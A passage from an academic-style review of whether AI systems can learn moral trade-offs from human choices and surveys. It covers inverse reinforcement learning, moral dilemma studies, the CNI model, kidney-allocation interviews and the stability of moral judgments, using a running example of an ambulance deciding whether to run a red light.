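None of these experiments used demonstrations or answers from people. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues simulated the agents in both of their 2026 papers, Glazier and colleagues computed their demonstrations, and Peschl and colleagues used trained agents and a program to answer questions. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues have tested a related method on real data, but only for single choices, not sequences of actions. They expect real records to be fairly easy to collect by observing people whose values guide their behaviour.

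The assumption that people act on their weights is the most open to doubt. A simulated agent does so because its designer built it that way, but people often break rules they endorse. An ambulance driver might run more red lights than she thinks right because her shift is ending. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) would treat this as evidence that she gives the rule little weight.

Suppose the drivers' own judgments match the survey's weights of 0.5 per minute and 2 per violation, but near the end of a shift the wish to get home adds 1 to the score for running the light. They then run it half the time when it saves 2 minutes, since 0.5 × 2 + 1 − 2 = 0. An analyst who doesn't know about the temptation will fit a penalty of 1 and report an exchange rate of 2 minutes per violation instead of 4. More data from the ends of shifts would not correct this error, because the logged choices depend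 on the penalty and the temptation only through their difference.

Fear of punishment causes the opposite error. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues partly allow for it, because their model of the environment can include the chance that someone detects and punishes a violation. But they assume that an agent considers anything besides its values, such as its own needs and goals, only to break a tie, which rules out temptation. They acknowledge that their method doesn't cover people who behave otherwise.

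Analysts could instead add temptation to the model. If the log included when shifts started and ended, they could estimate how much the wish to go home affects drivers' choices and leave it out of the machine's objective. This works only for temptations that analysts have thought of and that vary in the data. They also have to decide which motives count as temptations. Tiredness seems an obvious one, but a driver's sympathy for a frightened patient might be a distortion or a good reason to hurry, and analysts can't tell which from the log.

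Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pool records of behaviour from many people with different goals. They assume most human behaviour is ethical, whatever people are trying to achieve, so pooling should cancel out individual lapses. Their agent loses reward for actions that people almost never take and that it favours more than they do. It gains reward for actions that people strongly prefer but it neglects. In one test, a robot had to fetch milk from across a room containing 16 babies, five of them crying, and its original reward did not account for the babies. With the correction, it learned to avoid the quiet babies and comforted more of the crying ones than the simulated humans did.

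Those simulated humans wandered at random but followed each ethical rule 95% of the time, so the experiment was built on the assumption that most people behave well. That is plausible for stepping on babies but not for speeding. On a road where most drivers exceed the limit, the method would treat speeding as normal. Rarity is also a poor sign of wrongness. Nobody drives an ambulance around the same block four times, but no rule forbids it. Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2022) object in *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* that simply counting what people do is likely to produce many constraints that aren't real.

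A defender of IRL can also argue that choices are better evidence than survey answers, because a driver who waits at a red light gives up time, while a survey respondent who insists on nine minutes gives up nothing. This is a good argument when the person who makes the choice bears the consequences. But much of the danger from running a red light falls on pedestrians. The driver's behaviour shows what the rule is worth to her, which may be much less than it is worth to the people it protects.

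Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Value Alignment or Misalignment*, criticize the idea that IRL could guarantee ethical AI. In Wu and Lin's summary, IRL may inherit unethical tendencies from its data and can't infer temporally complex norms. Wu and Lin reply that their method can keep updating its counts, so that an outdated norm stops affecting the agent. Updating handles norms that change, but not norms that depend on what has already happened. For example, driving away from a parked car is fine unless the driver has just dented it, but a score based only on the present moment would be the same in both cases.

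Arnold and colleagues also say that ethical appraisal involves counterfactuals, meaning what someone would have done in other circumstances. Two ambulance drivers might both wait at every red light, one out of respect for the rule and the other because of the cameras. If every junction in the log had a camera, a researcher couldn't use the log to tell the drivers apart. The researcher could ask them why they waited, or look at what they do where there is no camera.

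Arnold and colleagues conclude that AI systems need a hybrid design that can represent norms explicitly. Under such a design, running a red light would count as a violation no matter how many drivers did it, so common misconduct would not redefine the rule. The designer would still have to choose the penalty. If she took it from the end-of-shift logs, it would be 1, although the drivers think it should be 2.

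## Do people weigh rules against outcomes as the formula assumes?

The ambulance drivers in the last example had a definite penalty in mind, but real people may not. Fitting a model with weights to people's answers can produce a penalty even if they reached those answers in some other way. Researchers therefore need questions whose answers could show that people don't weigh rules against outcomes.

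### Consistent compromises

The best evidence that people do weigh rules against outcomes comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They described a war that one country is certain to win. If it fights only the enemy's army, millions of soldiers on both sides will die. If it also bombs cities, civilians will die, but the enemy will surrender sooner and fewer soldiers will die. In one version, 6 million soldiers will die if every civilian is spared, but killing 4 million civilians would save all of those soldiers. Respondents could pick either extreme or one of three options in between. Standard dilemmas, such as the runaway trolley, allow only the extremes.

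The 1,745 respondents, all American adults, answered 21 versions of this question. The number of soldiers at risk ranged from 2 to 7 million, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. Respondents then answered all 21 again with one change to the story. Overall, 71% chose a compromise at least once. In the baseline story, where the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts, 64% compromised at least once, 17% always saved all the soldiers and 14% always spared all the civilians. The other 6% switched between the two extremes. Accidental answers can't explain the compromises, because 85% of those who compromised did so at least three times.

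Guzmán and colleagues then checked whether each person's choices were consistent with each other, using a condition from economics called the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP). Roughly, if someone's choices show that she likes one outcome at least as much as another, directly or through a chain of comparisons, none of her other choices may show that she likes the second more.

Two choices are enough to violate it. Suppose that, with 5 million soldiers and 4 million civilians at stake, a respondent saves all the soldiers and no civilians, although she could have saved 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. In another version, with 7 million soldiers and 2 million civilians at stake, she saves 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, although she could have saved all 7 million soldiers. She has then ranked saving 5 million soldiers at least as high as saving the mixture,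 and saving the mixture at least as high as saving 7 million soldiers. No score that rises with every life saved can account for both choices, because it would have to be higher for 7 million soldiers than for 5 million.

In the baseline story, 71% of respondents never violated GARP, compared with 77% and 78% in the other two stories. Random answers would typically produce 61 violations out of a possible 152. The researchers also simulated respondents who reacted to the numbers as the real group did but drew each answer independently, and these typically had 45 violations. People who always choose the same extreme can't violate GARP, so only the compromisers' answers test consistency. In the baseline story, 59% of compromisers had no violations and 92% had seven or fewer.

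An inflexible rule can produce consistent compromises, although Guzmán and colleagues conclude that none could and that the mind weighs the competing values and picks the best available option. A respondent who always saved half the soldiers and half the civilians would satisfy GARP apart from rounding, because her choices maximize the product of the number of soldiers and the number of civilians saved. She could do this without thinking about how much either kind of life is worth. This rule can't explain the overall results, though, since respondents saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

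### An exchange rate that moves

The compromises support the idea that people weigh rules against outcomes, but they contradict the simple formula. Suppose a civilian counts for as much as two soldiers. With 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers at stake, sparing all the civilians scores 8, saving all the soldiers scores 6, and saving half of each scores 7. If a civilian counts for only 1.2 soldiers, the scores are 4.8, 6 and 5.4. In both cases the compromise scores between the two extremes. Guzmán and colleagues prove that any score with fixed weights is highest at one extreme, except when the two tie exactly. Most respondents were therefore not applying a fixed exchange rate.

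To describe the group's average answers, the researchers fitted a curved score:

score = α^(1/σ) × c^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − α)^(1/σ) × s^((σ−1)/σ)

Here c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. The parameter σ controls how strongly choices respond to the number of soldiers saved per civilian death. Its estimated value was close to 2, which makes the score roughly √(αc) + √((1 − α)s). Because of the square roots, each additional life of one kind adds less to the score than the one before.

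In the baseline story, α was 0.61. One more civilian was worth about 1.25 soldiers if equal numbers of each survived, but about 2.5 soldiers if four times as many soldiers as civilians survived. A designer who wanted a single exchange rate would have to choose a point on the curve. The curve's exact shape may also partly reflect averaging, since a group of people with different fixed rates can produce a smooth curve.

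The weights also changed with the story. α rose to 0.80 among the roughly half of respondents who read that the soldiers had volunteered, and fell to 0.49 among the others, who read that the civilians had supported the war. With equal numbers of survivors, a civilian was worth about 2.1 soldiers in the first story and 1.0 in the second. Yet most people whose answers changed remained consistent within each story.

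Guzmán and colleagues take this as evidence that the mind builds a new set of weights for each situation and discards it afterwards. The survey may have encouraged the change, because it told respondents that everything was the same as before except for one fact. But if the researchers are right, a person can give perfectly consistent answers to 21 questions about one war and still have no weights that carry over to another. The same would apply to someone who answered consistently about ambulances at red lights.

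### Refusing the trade

Another view is that people don't weigh some prohibitions at all. In the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, as Guzmán and colleagues present it, the thought of harming an innocent person sets off an emotional alarm, while slower reasoning adds up costs and benefits. The alarm's demand is absolute, so people can't compromise between it and the reasoning. Cushman and Greene called this idea speculative and asked for a test. It implies that people should always choose an extreme, so the results of the war dilemma count against it as a general account.

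Some respondents may still have followed an absolute rule. In the baseline story, 14% spared every civilian in all 21 versions, and this rose to 36% when the soldiers had volunteered. But each civilian death could save at most seven soldiers, so someone willing to sacrifice a civilian only to save ten or more would have given the same answers as someone following an absolute rule.

Baron and Spranca (1997), in *Protected Values*, studied values that people say they would not give up for any benefit. They found that this resistance tends to go with insensitivity to quantity, meaning that people consider a small violation as bad as a large one. Neither attitude fits a penalty multiplied by the number of violations, because refusing every trade requires an infinite penalty and insensitivity to quantity requires a penalty that doesn't grow with the harm.

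Philip Tetlock's research on taboo trade-offs suggests that people can object to the weighing itself. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock and colleagues (2000) described a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend money on saving a child. Participants judged him more harshly if he took a long time to decide, even when he saved the child, but they thought better of him for taking his time when he had to choose between two children.

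This difference limits what the war dilemma can show. The dilemma sets lives against lives, and people expect a decent person to weigh that kind of choice. Respondents who compromised there might still refuse to trade lives for money, or a patient's privacy for a hospital's convenience.

### Separating rules from consequences

In a standard dilemma, a person who refuses to push someone in front of a trolley might be following a rule against killing, ignoring the number of lives at stake, or reluctant to act. *Consequences, Norms, and Generalized Inaction in Moral Dilemmas* (Gawronski, Armstrong and colleagues, 2017) presents the CNI (consequences, norms, inaction) model, which is designed to separate these possibilities.

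Each dilemma has four versions. A moral norm either forbids the action or requires it, and the action does either more good than harm or more harm than good. The model then treats each answer as the result of up to three steps:

1. With probability C, the consequences decide the answer.
2. If they don't, the norm decides it with probability N.
3. If neither does, the person chooses inaction with probability I and action otherwise.

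Multiplying the probabilities along each path gives the predicted share of people who choose inaction. The last column is an invented example with C = 0.4, N = 0.5 and I = 0.5.

| Norm | Effect of acting | Probability of inaction | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbids acting | More good than harm | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 45% |
| Forbids acting | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 85% |
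| Requires acting | More good than harm | (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 15% |
| Requires acting | More harm than good | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)I | 55% |

The first two rows differ by C, here 40 percentage points. The first and third rows differ by (1 − C)N, here 30 points, which gives N once C is known.

These parameters are probabilities, not the weights a designer needs, and N ÷ C is not an exchange rate. For example, someone might violate a norm only if doing so saves more than four lives. If five lives are always at stake, she follows the consequences every time, so C is 1. If three are always at stake, she follows the norm whenever the two conflict, so C is 0 and N is 1. The parameters change while her exchange rate stays the same, because the model records only whether an action does more good than harm, not how much more.

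Even the comparison between C and N depends on the order of the steps. In the example, consequences decide 40% of answers, norms decide 30% and neither decides the remaining 30%. If the norm came first, N would be 0.3 and C would be 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or 0.57. Both orders predict exactly the same answers, but N is larger than C only when consequences come first.

In *Consequences, Norms, and Inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2020) argue that the model is wrong to treat a bias against causing harm through action as a separate influence, because that bias is part of what makes people give rule-based answers. They also argue that participants may not share the researchers' view of which option has the better consequences or which norm applies. This would explain why some people choose an option that supposedly has worse consequences and breaks the norm.

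Gawronski and colleagues (2020) replied in *On the Validity of the CNI Model of Moral Decision-Making* that their critics had misunderstood the model and confused a pattern of behaviour with the mental process behind it. The inaction parameter applies in all four versions, including those where the norm requires action, so it can't be just another name for following norms. This answers the first criticism better than the second, because separating participants' answers more carefully won't reveal what they meant if they and the researchers disagree about what a dilemma involves.

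If a designer estimates a rule penalty using only dilemmas in which the rule forbids acting, the estimate will include any general reluctance to act. A car that applied this penalty to a rule requiring action, such as stopping to help after a collision, would give that rule too much weight.

Whether something counts as a violation can also depend on the circumstances. Awad, Levine and colleagues (*When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, 2022) asked people when it is acceptable to cut in line. The answers depended on the context, and a model that represented how people evaluate each situation predicted them better than standard machine-learning methods. Someone who goes to the front of a deli queue to ask for a napkin may hardly seem to be breaking the rule, since the queue is meant to decide who gets served first. The formula would still subtract the full penalty unless the designer had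 specified this exception in advance.

### What people say they are doing

Interviews show more directly how people decide. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) asked 20 members of the American public which of two patients should get a kidney and why. The interviewers then described five ways of making such decisions. Many participants said their approach was closest to giving each feature of a patient a weight and adding up the results. However, they could say which features mattered more but not by how much, and their explanations of particular choices often described a different method.

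Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise transformed a feature before considering it. For example, some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Suppose one of them thinks having dependents is worth four extra years of life. An analyst who compares only patients with no dependents and patients with two will estimate that each dependent is worth two years. The fitted model will then rank a patient with two dependents above a patient who has one dependent but would live a year longer, although the participant would choose the second patient.

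Participants also ignored small differences. One disregarded a two-year difference in waiting time and decided on years of life instead. Ignoring small differences can produce choices that no score can represent. For example, someone might favour whoever has waited longer, but if the difference is two years or less, favour whoever would gain more years of life.

| Patient | Years waited | Years of life gained |
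|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 12 |
| B | 3 | 11 |
| C | 5 | 10 |

She chooses A over B and B over C, because the differences in waiting time are small. But she chooses C over A, because C has waited four years longer. No set of weights can produce a score that ranks A above B, B above C and C above A.

In difficult cases, some participants relied on a single important feature, while others gave each patient points. The weight participants gave one feature could also depend on others. One participant gave waiting time more weight when the patients were similar in other respects, and two counted dependents only if the dependents or the patient were young.

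Past behaviour, the feature closest to rule-breaking, mattered to participants for different reasons. Some held drinking or smoking against patients because they thought those patients were responsible for the damage, while others used it to predict whether a patient would look after the new kidney. Both groups might rank a current drinker below someone who had never drunk, and a survey would then estimate a similar penalty for both groups. But a patient who had given up drinking ten years ago might satisfy only the second group.

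Four participants changed their minds during the interview about whether something mattered, and six were unsure of their decisions. Twenty participants is too small a sample to show how common such behaviour is. Keswani and colleagues also took two of the three comparisons from an earlier study because people had often changed their answers to them, so the interviews probably contain more hard cases than usual. Participants' explanations may not match how they decided, and some participants confused their own method with the policy they would recommend.

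The interviews seem to conflict with the consistent answers about the war, which may be because the tasks were very different. The war dilemma had two quantities, both measured in lives, while each kidney comparison described patients by six unlike features. People may be able to balance two numbers but need shortcuts to compare obesity, crimes and years on a waiting list. A realistic rule penalty is likely to involve comparing unlike features, as the kidney task did.

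### Priorities about a whole policy

People have views about how a policy should work overall, as well as about individual cases. Flanigan and Si show mathematically that individual comparisons can miss these overall views entirely. They give three examples: that nobody should receive too little in the long run, that each group should receive a fair share, and that the policy should treat comparable people alike. Whether a decision in one case fits such a view depends on what the policy does in the others.

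Suppose a policy has to allocate two equally good kidneys between Ann and Ben, and a respondent wants each of them to get one. A survey asks who should get the first kidney. She wants it to go to whoever doesn't get the second, but she isn't told who that is. If she gives the two possibilities equal consideration, her reasons for choosing Ann or Ben cancel out, and her wish for each of them to get one has no effect on her answer. The same happens when the survey asks about the second kidney.

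Now suppose Ann is a relative, and the respondent puts a weight of 0.9 on equality and 0.1 on family. Because equality cancels out, only her preference for Ann affects her answers, and the fitted model gives Ann both kidneys. By her own weights, this policy scores 0.10, while giving each of them one kidney scores 0.95. More answers wouldn't help, because a respondent who cared only about family would give the same ones.

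The cancellation is exact only when the case is symmetrical and the respondent treats all policies alike. In less symmetrical cases, her answers can be misleading instead. Flanigan and Si describe someone who thinks Ann's share should be slightly above half. The reasons for giving Ann a kidney are then slightly stronger in each separate comparison, so a standard model fitted to these answers would give Ann everything.

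Similar priorities could apply to the ambulances. Residents might accept that an ambulance should run a red light to save four minutes, but object if nearly all the violations happened in one poor neighbourhood. Questions about single junctions would not reveal this objection, and a higher penalty would reduce violations everywhere without distributing them more fairly. Researchers would have to describe whole policies in the survey, or ask people directly what they want a policy to achieve.

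### Conflict behind a forced answer

Flanigan and Si's other concern is the kind of conflict in their trolley example of the mother and the thousand strangers. They reexamined the transcripts of the 20 kidney interviews for signs of indecision. They found at least one sign in 18 interviews, and signs on at least two of the three comparisons in eight. Their criteria included hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech, so these figures may overstate how often people were truly torn. Other remarks are harder to dismiss. One participant chose a patient and added, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

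Flanigan and Si's model keeps the evidence for each option separate. Suppose someone's reasons for running a red light have a total strength of 0.60 and her reasons for waiting total 0.58. In another case, the totals are 0.06 and 0.04. The difference is 0.02 in both cases, so a logit choice model predicts the same near-even split. They classify the first case as conflict, because strong reasons nearly balance, and the second as indifference, because neither option has much in its favour.

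In simulations of what happens when undecided people have to answer anyway, respondents compared candidates described by five features. When undecided, they flipped a coin, followed their most important priority or chose the candidate most like themselves. A standard model then estimated weights that were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. The resulting policies still made good choices on average, losing at most 2.6% of the value at stake in a typical decision. In the worst cases, they lost 17% to 39% of the largest amount that any decision could put at stake.

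Letting respondents report indecision made learning much faster in most of the simulations. In one setting with a moderate amount of indecision, the total error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 (the maximum is 2), compared with 0.34 when the analyst discarded the undecided answers. Even when respondents always gave a definite answer and the standard model described them perfectly, the error was 0.16. Undecided answers help because they show that the reasons are either closely balanced or weak. Separating conflict from indifference added almost nothing, so a single "can't decide" option may be enough.

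The gains could be smaller with real people. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that respondents might report indifference to avoid thinking, and that much of the benefit may depend on an algorithm choosing the questions. Their simulated respondents also reported indifference without error, which real people are unlikely to do. And if many people say they can't decide whether an ambulance should run a light to save four minutes, the designer still has to program the ambulance to do one or the other.

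## Do people give the same weights when asked again?

Someone who can't decide whether an ambulance should run a red light to save four minutes may say yes today and no next week. A rule-breaking penalty fitted to her answers would then depend partly on the day of the survey. Most elicitation studies can't detect this, because they question each person only once.

### The same kidney choices, ten times

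Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them to complete ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 scenarios, nearly all of them choices between two kidney patients. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the repeats harder to recognize. The results cover the 19 people in the first study and the 52 in the second who answered at least half of the questions.

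The researchers measured how often each person gave their more common answer. Someone who picks patient A in eight sessions out of ten is 80% stable, and the lowest possible figure is 50%. On the easy comparisons, where almost everyone agreed, people gave their usual answer about 99% of the time. In one of the hard comparisons in the larger study, one patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependent. The other would gain 20 years, had waited three and had no dependents. Respondents split 53 to 47, and individuals departed from their usual answer about 14% of the time.

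The paper's abstract reports that people changed their answers to controversial comparisons 10% to 18% of the time, but the averages in its tables range from about 10% to 14%. These figures understate how often two answers from the same person conflict. If someone picks A eight times and B twice, two of their answers chosen at random will differ about a third of the time.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main explanation. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On the comparison above, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, and the usual ones took 9.1. In the larger study, people had to confirm every choice, and they went back to change fewer than 2% of their answers to the repeated comparisons. The number of differences between the patients didn't matter much either, since the patients in one of the easy comparisons differed on all five features.

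The gap between the two patients' scores under the respondent's own fitted weights was a better predictor, with people changing their answers more often when the gap was smaller. A logit choice model predicts this, because a random error is more likely to reverse a small gap than a large one. Changed answers to close questions are therefore compatible with fixed weights. They are still a problem for elicitation, because people are most likely to change the answers that locate an exchange rate, such as those near four minutes in the ambulance survey.

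Boerstler and colleagues checked whether the weights themselves had changed by fitting a separate model to each session and comparing the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs. For comparison, the researchers generated answers by applying a fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of those answers agreed on only 88% of pairs, because 60 answers are too few to recover even a perfectly consistent rule. More than half of the disagreement between a person's sessions could therefore arise without any inconsistency.

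Boerstler and colleagues take the remaining gap of about eight percentage points as evidence that people changed how they decided. But the computer-generated answers contained no errors, so the gap could also arise if people kept the same weights and made random errors. The researchers were surprised that models of different people agreed on 73% to 75% of pairs, not far below the 80% for the same person. However, they fitted the models of different people to all of each person's sessions. This should make those models more accurate than models of a single session, so people probably agree with themselves more than this comparison suggests.

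### Unstable answers and unstable models

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with many more people. The study had 1,410 participants, and its results cover the 404 who completed at least three valid sessions, including 132 who completed all five. Sessions were about two days apart and contained 60 comparisons each. Eight features described each patient: child dependents, years of life gained, drinking, violent crimes, obesity, expected working hours, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

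On average, people departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on which of these six comparisons they were answering. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. The rates may be higher in the general public, because people who return for several sessions and pass every attention check are probably more careful than average.

The researchers call these changed answers response instability, and they distinguish them from model instability, which is change in the models fitted to a person's answers. They fitted one logistic model to each session, compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients, and corrected for agreement that would occur by chance:

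model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two models agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, their stability is 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6. Model stability depends only on which patient each model picks. Halving all of a model's weights changes none of its picks, so stability reflects the relative weights, which determine exchange rates. Errors from fitting a model to only 60 answers also affect it.

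Models from sessions further apart in time agreed slightly less (the correlation is −0.12, though the paper's text calls it positive). This decline is better evidence of real change than the disagreement between sessions alone, because purely random errors would affect sessions two days apart as much as sessions a week apart. However, more time between sessions usually also meant more questions in between, so the cause could be practice rather than the passing of days.

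Keswani and colleagues then divided the participants at the median of each measure, which gives four groups.

| Repeated answers | Session models | People | How they decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on few features, and increasingly on the most important one |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started with a broader mix, then narrowed it |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
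| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used many features and changed their relative importance |

A median split labels about half of the participants unstable on each measure, however stable people are overall, so the group sizes don't show how common instability is. They show that unstable answers and unstable models usually occur together, as one would expect if random answers also disturb the fitted models. The 55 people with unstable answers and stable models may have had fairly steady priorities but faced many choices between options they valued almost equally.

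For each person, the researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of the answers and tested it on the rest. The networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. Part of this gap is unavoidable, because the least stable people contradicted themselves more often. When the researchers instead trained on a single session and tested on later ones, errors for the least stable group increased with time in three of four cases. Noise alone would not cause this increase, so some of these people's priorities probably changed.

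Training one GPT-2 language model on everybody's answers did not solve the problem. The gap between the most and least stable groups was only 0.05, but the model made more errors in all four groups than the individual models did.

### Changing sides on a moral rule

None of these kidney choices involved breaking a rule. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, used six sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by sacrificing others. They asked 288 people to rate on a seven-point scale whether the person should do it, then asked again six to eight days later. On average, 14% of participants changed sides on a given dilemma, with a range of 8% to 20% across the six. Those who changed sides moved by an average of 3.6 points, more than half the length of the scale, so most were not just making a small shift across the midpoint. About 54%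 of participants changed sides on at least one dilemma.

A week later, 241 of them answered a third time. Participants who had switched sides on a dilemma had about five times the odds of switching again, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong conclude that the switches generally didn't last. They also found little sign that reflection had caused the switches. Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and these participants made 19% of the switches between the first two surveys.

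Even with five times the odds, the published figures imply that only very roughly a third of the earlier changes were reversed, since just 12% of judgments changed sides in the second interval. Random variation around a fixed view would reverse about half of them, because a person who changes sides is equally likely to be leaving her usual answer, in which case she will probably return to it, or returning to it, in which case she will probably stay. The results are therefore consistent with some lasting change as well as noise.

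Other research finds more stability. Luttrell and Togans (2021) ran five longitudinal studies of attitudes towards 19 topics and found that the more people based an attitude on morality, the more stable it was, although the effect varied by topic. Ng, Luke and Gawronski report in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms* that earlier studies using the CNI model measured people twice and found correlations above 0.80 for sensitivity to consequences and for sensitivity to norms, but only 0.41 for the general preference for inaction.

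These findings are compatible with people changing their minds about single dilemmas, because averaging over many dilemmas removes much of that variation. But a high correlation shows only that people who put more weight on norms than others did so both times. If everyone's rule penalty doubled between the two surveys, the correlation could still be perfect. A designer needs to know how large the penalty is, as well as whose is larger.

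Faiciuc (2025), in *Stability and Shift in Repeated Moral Judgments*, came closer to testing an exchange rate directly. She gave 179 people a version of the bridge dilemma repeatedly while the number of lives saved rose and fell. Most answered consistently, but 24.6% showed either a threshold or hysteresis, in which the point where people change their answer depends on their earlier answers. For example, someone might first approve at ten lives as the number rises, but keep approving down to five as it falls. The scoring formula predicts a threshold, whereas hysteresis would give one person two exchange rates. The published abstract combines both in a single figure, so how common hysteresis was can't be determined from it.

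### What instability does to a penalty

None of these studies estimated an exchange rate in each session and compared the results. The ambulance example shows how different kinds of instability would affect an exchange rate. The table below compares the original survey with three ways a repeat could differ.

| Answers | Approve at 4 minutes | Approve at 6 minutes | Benefit weight | Penalty | Exchange rate |
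|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original survey | 50% | 73% | 0.5 | 2 | 4 minutes |
| Random errors are twice as large | 50% | 62% | 0.25 | 1 | 4 minutes |
| Respondents object more to the violation | 38% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.5 | 5 minutes |
| One in five says "wait" without reading | 40% | 58% | 0.37 | 1.9 | 5.1 minutes |

If the random error in people's answers doubles, both weights halve and the rate stays at 4 minutes, as with the careless respondents in the first ambulance example. If people instead object more to the violation, only the penalty rises, and the rate rises with it. A researcher who repeated only the six-minute question couldn't tell these cases apart, because approval would fall from 73% to 62% in both.

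Noise makes the rate harder to estimate even when it doesn't change the rate. With 100 answers at each saving, the standard error of the rate is about 0.4 minutes in the original survey and 0.8 when the errors double. The researcher would need four times as many answers to match the original precision.

Some noise also changes the rate. If a fifth of respondents say "wait" without reading the question, the fitted rate rises to 5.1 minutes, although nobody's view of red lights has changed. The answers look almost the same as if people's objections had really increased, at least at 4 and 6 minutes. A question about saving 30 minutes would help distinguish the two, because approval would be about 80% with inattentive respondents but near 100% if views had really changed.

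The halved penalty matters when an engineer adds it to a score whose scale doesn't shrink with it. On the learned scale from the first ambulance example, where each minute saved adds 0.3, copying the original penalty of 2 meant that the ambulance had to save almost seven minutes to justify breaking the rule. Copying the penalty of 1 from the noisier survey would lower that to 3.3 minutes, so the ambulance would break the rule for half the benefit only because people answered less consistently. The engineer can avoid this by setting the penalty from the indifference point, which is four minutes in both surveys.

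Copying both survey weights preserves the ratio between them, but not their size relative to the score's other terms. Suppose the system also subtracts a fixed 0.8 for the danger of a collision. With the original weights, running the light to save 6 minutes scores 3 − 2 − 0.8 = 0.2, so the ambulance runs the light. With the halved weights, it scores 1.5 − 1 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the ambulance waits. Noise can therefore make a system more or less likely to break the rule, depending on which terms the engineer takes from the survey.

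### Which changes should count?

If a respondent's rate really changes, someone has to decide which rate to use. Suppose she would run the light to save 4 minutes in March but would need to save 9 in June, with a benefit weight of 0.5 in both months. An analyst who pools her answers from both months, at savings of 4 and 9 minutes, will estimate a rate of 6.5 minutes, which she held in neither month. The pooled benefit weight also falls to 0.36, which makes her change of mind look like carelessness.

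Keswani and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow legitimate changes, such as those from learning or reflection, and ignore those from fatigue or wandering attention. Repeated questions can help separate random errors from lasting changes, but a lasting change can have either kind of cause. The people in their study who came to rely on fewer features may have worked out what mattered to them or grown tired of reading about eight features, and their choices would be the same in either case.

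The respondents with the most stable answers may not be the most reliable. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers tended to give ratings that differed more from their fitted weights, probably because they said that several features mattered but based their choices on only a few. Relying on so few features may partly explain their consistency, and they might not want a hospital to make decisions that way.

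Reflection can also change the weight that people put on rules. Ng, Luke and Gawronski found that people became more sensitive to moral norms when they thought about reasons for their choices. A survey that encourages reflection might therefore produce a larger rule penalty than one that doesn't. The researchers didn't control which reasons participants considered, so the result doesn't show that they had found better ones. This weakens a designer's case for preferring the larger penalty because people had thought harder about it.

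The right correction depends on why the answers changed. Some training methods give recent choices more weight, which suits a respondent who is learning but not one who is getting tired. Others tolerate random errors and might discard a real change of mind as noise. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. An interviewer could show the respondent her answers from March and June and ask which one she stands by and why. Her explanation might be inaccurate, since people often misjudge what influenced them, but it would give the designer a reason to prefer one answer.

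Even a respondent who passes these tests has shown stability only over a short period. The kidney studies and the study of sacrificial dilemmas lasted up to two weeks, but an ambulance service might use the same penalty for years. The service would have to repeat the survey during that time and decide in advance how large a change in the rate would justify reprogramming the vehicles.

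## Do weights elicited in one setting hold in another?

Even if the ambulance service repeated its survey every year and always got the same answer, four minutes per violation, it would still be applying that rate to junctions, patients and vehicles the survey never described. The rate might change with how researchers ask the question, what situation they describe, or who makes the decision. Residents may want a higher rate outside a school, and a vehicle can detect a school. An increase caused by asking for a yes or no instead of a number is harder to handle, because nothing on the road corresponds to the difference in question format.

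### Equivalent questions, different answers

Procedure invariance requires that equivalent ways of asking reveal the same preference. *Moral preference reversals* (Landy, Lemli and colleagues, 2024) reports violations of it in six studies with 719 people. The studies compared two cases. In one, someone kills one person directly and violently to save many people. In the other, someone causes one person's death indirectly to save a few. An objection to direct violence therefore competes with the larger number of lives saved, much as a rule competes with an outcome.

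An earlier poster by the same researchers, *Violations of Procedure Invariance in Moral Judgments of Sacrificial Dilemmas* (2023), gives the figures, which were 100 people saved by direct killing and five by indirect killing. Some participants chose which act was more right, and others rated each act. In a third format, called matching, one of the numbers was missing, and participants filled in the value that would make the acts equally right. For example, a participant might answer that direct killing would have to save 20 people to be as right as indirect killing that saves five. That answer implies that direct killing to save 100 is more right than indirect killing to save five.

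| Comparison | Participants | Favoured direct killing in choice or rating | Favoured direct killing in matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and matching, different people | 97 | 60% | 92% |
| Rating and matching, different people | 93 | 53% | 93% |
| Both formats, same people | 134 | 53% | 86% |

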